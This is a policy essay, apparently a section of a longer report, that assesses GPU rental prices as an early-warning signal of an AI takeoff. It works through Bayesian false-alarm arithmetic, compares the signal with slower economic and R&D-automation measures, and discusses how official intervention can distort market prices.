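Bayes' rule gives the probability of a takeoff after a surge in rents:

probability = p × L / (p × L + 1 − p)

Here *p* is the probability before the surge, and the likelihood ratio *L* is how many times more likely a surge is during a takeoff than otherwise. The numbers in this part are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

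Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of a takeoff in a given year, and a surge is five times likelier in a takeoff. After a surge the probability is

0.05 × 5 / (0.25 + 0.95) = 21%

If the forecaster then learns that an earthquake has closed a chip factory, a surge is less surprising even without a takeoff. If this cuts the ratio to two, the probability of a takeoff is only about 10%.

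The ratio of true to false alarms depends heavily on how often rents surge for other reasons. Suppose five of 100 years have a takeoff, and 60% of takeoffs cause a surge in rents. There would then be three true alarms. If rents also surged in 12% of the other 95 years, there would be about 11 false alarms.

| Chance of a surge in a year without a takeoff | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a takeoff after a surge | False alarms for each real one |
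|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10 | 34% | 1.9 |
| 12% | 5 | 21% | 3.8 |
| 30% | 2 | 10% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 6% | 16 |

The short history of H100 rents fits the lower rows better. Rents surged twice in about four years, in 2023 and again in 2026. If neither surge was part of a takeoff, the bottom row applies and a surge is almost no evidence of one. If the 2026 surge was part of a takeoff, there was one false alarm in three years, and the ratio is 1.8. Two surges are far too few to estimate the ratio reliably, but five looks optimistic for rents alone.

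Requiring several signals would help. Suppose the full rule triggers a warning in only 10% of ordinary years but detects 40% of takeoffs instead of 60%. The ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate rises from 1.2 to 4, and the probability of a takeoff after a warning is 17%.

Forecasters can multiply the ratios of separate signals only if the signals are independent both when a takeoff is under way and when one isn't. If a surge in rents has a ratio of five and a jump in spending has a ratio of three, multiplying them gives 15 and a probability of 44%. But a large fundraising round could raise both rents and spending, so the second signal might add much less. If the spending jump had an effective ratio of 1.3, the probability would be about 25%.

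A year without a surge is also weak evidence against a takeoff. With the same assumptions as in the 12% row, it lowers the probability of a takeoff from 5% to 2.3%. It can't rule one out, because a lab could speed up its research without renting more chips.

A more direct way to estimate the ratio is to ask forecasters about it. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that organisers can check who is accurate. Questions about rents would suit such a tournament because published prices would settle them. Organisers could also ask what share of a lab's research will be done by AI a year from now if rents surge, and what share if they don't. A wide gap between the answers would mean that forecasters consider rents informative, and later results would show whether they were right.

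### Slower measures that say more

The economist William Nordhaus asked in 2021 whether the world was approaching an economic singularity, in which AI makes growth faster and faster. He proposed six tests:

- machines can replace workers more easily
- productivity grows at a rising rate
- a rising share of income goes to the owners of capital
- the economy uses more capital for each dollar of output
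- computers and software make up a rising share of capital
- productivity gains that official statistics miss become larger

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The Takeoff Tracker updates three of his tests, which cover productivity growth, capital's share of income, and the share of computers and software. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab drops two others because nobody produces timely data for them. It also drops the test on capital per dollar of output because that ratio could rise if companies accumulate machines before output responds, then fall if each machine later produces far more.

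Compute rents would have trouble meeting that last standard. A takeoff could raise them, or lower them if the supply of chips grew fast enough. The lab prefers direct measures of economic impact to "more leading, speculative indicators", and rents are the latter.

The tracker has 12 indicators, including output growth, real interest rates and electricity generation. Seven are currently neutral, three show mild evidence of a takeoff and two show strong evidence. If the indicators were independent and nothing had changed, about 2.4 would show at least mild evidence by chance. Five do, but the lab sees no decisive evidence of a takeoff.

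The two strong readings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in the capital stock, are less dramatic than they sound because both continue old upward trends. The tracker fits a trend to data up to 2019 but holds it flat from 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising as before ends up far above the expected level. A rent monitor that held its trend flat would have the opposite problem. The rent of an ageing chip normally falls, so even normal rents would end up below the expected level.

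The tracker also compares one-year averages. If an indicator doubled overnight, its average would have risen by only 50% after six months. Averaging is sensible for noisy economic data, but a fast takeoff could be well under way before the tracker showed it.

A more direct approach is to measure how much of AI research is automated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, from tests of how well AI does research tasks to lists of what AI systems may do without human approval. One of the two that concern compute is how a lab divides its chips between training, experiments, its own AI agents and its customers. If the agents' share grows relative to the customers', AI is probably doing more of the research.

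The share of research spending that goes to compute should rise as AI replaces researchers, but it also rises when chips become more expensive. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on staff, a compute share of 75%. If rents rise by 40% and nothing else changes, the share rises to 81%, and it looks as if the lab has automated some of its work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A good rental index would let them correct for it, at least for labs that rent their chips at current prices.

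Many of their metrics also record automation only after it has happened. The labs hold the data and might understate it to avoid government intervention. Labs have less control over market rents, so rents offer a rough check on what the labs report. If a lab reported that its research was proceeding as usual while it outbid everyone else for chips, the mismatch would be worth investigating.

| Measure | Frequency | What it tracks | Main weakness |
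|---|---|---|---|
| Rental indexes | Daily | Demand for chips relative to supply | Many possible causes |
| US Census Bureau survey | Every two weeks | Share of companies that use AI | Says little about how much they use it |
| Takeoff Tracker | Monthly, mostly as one-year averages | Growth, productivity and capital | Late in a fast takeoff |
| Metrics of research automation | Up to each lab | How much AI research AI does | Labs hold the data |

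Rental prices are a much faster signal than other measures. A forecaster could see a surge on the day it began, but would then need the slower measures to find out what it meant. Sarma and colleagues identify a lack of real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains in AI capability. A rental index would fit well with the signals they recommend, particularly because most of their best indicators are private.

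### What governments collect today

As of December 2026, apparently no government uses compute rents to watch for an AI takeoff. The closest thing in the United States is a July 2026 note by Federal Reserve staff, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), which assembles public indicators of AI's capabilities, costs, adoption and economic effects. It concludes that the economy is still in a phase of building infrastructure, without broad displacement of workers.

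Soto and colleagues' cost data include the price of leading chips per unit of performance and Korean export prices for memory. The chip data compare models by release date, so they show that newer chips offer more for the money, but not that the same H100 cost 41% more to rent in April 2026 than six months before. Soto and colleagues think token prices are worth monitoring, but they don't publish a series because large customers may not pay the posted rates. Rental prices have the same problem, which confidential data would largely solve.

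The US Bureau of Labor Statistics would be an obvious agency to collect such data. It already collects companies' prices in confidence for its producer price indexes. FRED's *Producer Price Index by Commodity* includes an index for hosting and other IT infrastructure services that goes back to December 2008, and the March 2026 figure was available by mid-April. The index isn't specific to accelerators, so ordinary web hosting prices could mask a surge in GPU rents. A separate index for accelerators would fix this, but companies take part voluntarily and the largest cloud providers might decline.

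Governments can also publish official statistics more often than monthly. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *流通领域重要生产资料市场价格6月上旬14涨33降3平* (2026) covers prices for 50 important production materials, including steel, lithium battery material and polysilicon. The figures for the first ten days of June came out on 14 June. A government that can collect and publish these prices so quickly could do the same for GPU-hours. For now, private firms track GPU rents in China too. SMM (2026), a company best known for metal prices, announced a spot index of Chinese GPU rents that would start on 3 July 2026.

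Other US agencies could each obtain part of the picture:

- The Commerce Department could ask about prices and tenants when data centres apply for licences under the remote-access rule.
- The Federal Reserve could ask the banks it supervises for the contract rates behind their loans to neoclouds.
- The CFTC could see who holds large positions in compute futures, if exchanges ever list them.

Whichever agency collects the records, they should include the chip model, the number of chips, the start date, the length of the contract and any right to cancel. A right to cancel can change what a price means, as it does in Google's contract with SpaceX. The records would be most valuable for the private contracts, which probably cover at least 85% of AI compute. Officials would learn more about the leading labs' demand from even ten or twenty of the largest than from any public index.

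Governments could also measure compute use directly. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting on how labs use compute and what share of their research budgets goes to it, perhaps with only industry totals published. The EU's AI Act already requires some companies to disclose the compute they used to train a model. Confidential reports on internal use would show when a lab moves existing chips from serving customers to research, which is the change that rental prices track worst.

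### What officials could do with an alarm

A warning that raises the probability of a takeoff from 5% to 21% can justify inexpensive, reversible steps. At 21%, an action that helps only in a takeoff is worth taking if the harm it would prevent in one is at least 1/0.21, or 4.8, times its cost. The benefit would have to be about ten times the cost at 10%, and 20 times at the original 5%. An inquiry to three labs costs very little, so it easily meets this threshold. A ban on large training runs would cost so much that officials would want much better evidence first.

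The most useful response to a price spike is probably to investigate its cause. Officials could ask labs how they are using their chips, and ask to test unreleased models sooner. They could also ask chipmakers whether a shipment is late, and might find within a day that this explains the spike.

Sarma and colleagues argue that different policies need different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, while help for displaced workers can respond to changes in jobs and wages. Rents don't measure either of these, but an agency can use them to decide when to test models or look harder at employment data. It should then base its policy on the results.

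They also advise against "trip wires" that trigger a policy response automatically. AI has already crossed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, such as passing professional exams, without any dramatic change in policy. Officials find it hard to choose a threshold in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

### When traders expect officials to act

Knowledge at Wharton calls the problem a hall of mirrors and gives an example from the economist Itay Goldstein. Regulators want to see a very low share price before they rescue Citibank. But if investors expect a rescue, they bid the price up, and the regulators don't see the low price that would have justified stepping in.

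*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) works out when acting on a price makes it useless as a signal. In the paper's model, traders know a company's true condition, while an official knows it only roughly and tries to infer the rest from the price. The official wants to intervene only if the company is in bad condition, and intervention would raise its value. A company in bad condition that will get help can then have the same price as a healthier one that won't.

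With compute, officials would worry about a high price rather than a low one. Suppose they would respond to a takeoff by capping large training runs, which would lower next year's rents by $8 an hour.

| What traders expect next year | Forward price without a cap | Forward price if officials cap only in a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | $5 | $5 |
| A strong boom | $12 | $12 |
| A takeoff | $20 | $12 |

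If traders trust officials to act correctly, the forward price is $12 in both a boom and a takeoff, so officials can't tell which is coming. If officials treat $12 as a boom and do nothing, traders who foresee a takeoff will pay $20. But officials will impose the cap when they see $20, and rents will turn out to be $12. The traders will then lose money, so no price is consistent with how officials and traders respond to it.

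An automatic rule would lead to the same contradiction in a takeoff. If the law imposed a cap whenever the forward price passed $15, a price of $20 would trigger the cap and a price of $12 would not. Bond and colleagues show more generally that officials who commit to a rule based only on one price can't always intervene when they should.

The best remedy is for officials to have their own information. In the model, they can act correctly if their estimate is never wrong by more than half the intervention's effect, which is $4 for a cap with an effect of $8. If officials use confidential data to estimate what rents would be without the cap, and are always within $4, an estimate below $16 means a boom and one above $16 means a takeoff. If the error could be larger, some estimates would fit both. Private data and market prices are therefore complements, and a government can't save money by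 monitoring the market instead of the labs.

Bond and colleagues also consider other remedies:

- Officials could watch two securities that respond differently to the same news, such as a company's shares and its bonds. This prevents some mistakes when officials are already fairly well informed, but doesn't help if they know little.
- They could publish their own estimate before the market sets a price. This has a similar benefit, but companies might share less with an agency that publishes what it learns.
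- An exchange could list a contract that pays $1 if the government intervenes. In the example, a forward price of $12 with the contract near zero would mean a boom, and $12 with the contract near $1 would mean a takeoff. This works even if officials know almost nothing, as long as everyone can verify whether they intervened.

The contract on intervention is elegant, but it relies on traders who know the truth. The people who know most about compute work at a few labs, and many of them couldn't legally or safely trade on what they know.

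Bond and Goldstein (2011), in *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices*, drop the assumption that the market as a whole knows everything. Each trader has part of the information and decides how much to risk on it. When officials use their own information to offset bad outcomes, traders face less risk and trade more boldly, so the price contains more information. If officials rely on the price instead, traders lose this protection and trade less. Officials would therefore do better to commit in advance to giving the price less weight than it seems to deserve. Bond and Goldstein note that one way to do this is to appoint a policymaker who is overconfident about his own information.

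The advice reverses if the government would amplify the trend. A government that responded to a takeoff by renting huge numbers of chips for its own AI programme would push rents up further. Bond and Goldstein find that in such cases, relying more on the price makes it more informative. They also find that adding more securities doesn't reliably help and can reduce the information in prices. Signals that aren't prices, such as the number of chips running or surveys of companies that use AI, are safer additions to a compute monitor.

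These models describe securities, whose prices depend on the future much more than the on-demand rent of a GPU-hour does. An expected cap on training next year would lower forward prices and long contract rates right away, but might not change today's on-demand rent. It could even raise that rent if labs hurried to finish their training runs first. Officials who fear circularity therefore have a reason to watch on-demand rents alongside the one-year contracts, even though on-demand rents are noisier.

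An official warning of a takeoff could also make tenants hoard chips. Rents would then rise again, and the monitor would show an even larger surprise, which would seem to confirm the warning. Officials could reduce this risk by making their inquiries privately before they announce anything.

Labs would learn what triggers an inquiry. A lab that wanted to avoid one could rent through private contracts, spread its purchases over several months or divert chips from its own customers, all of which would keep the public index steady. Confidential reporting of contracts and internal compute use would make private contracts and gradual purchases much harder to hide, and would reveal diverted chips if labs reported honestly.
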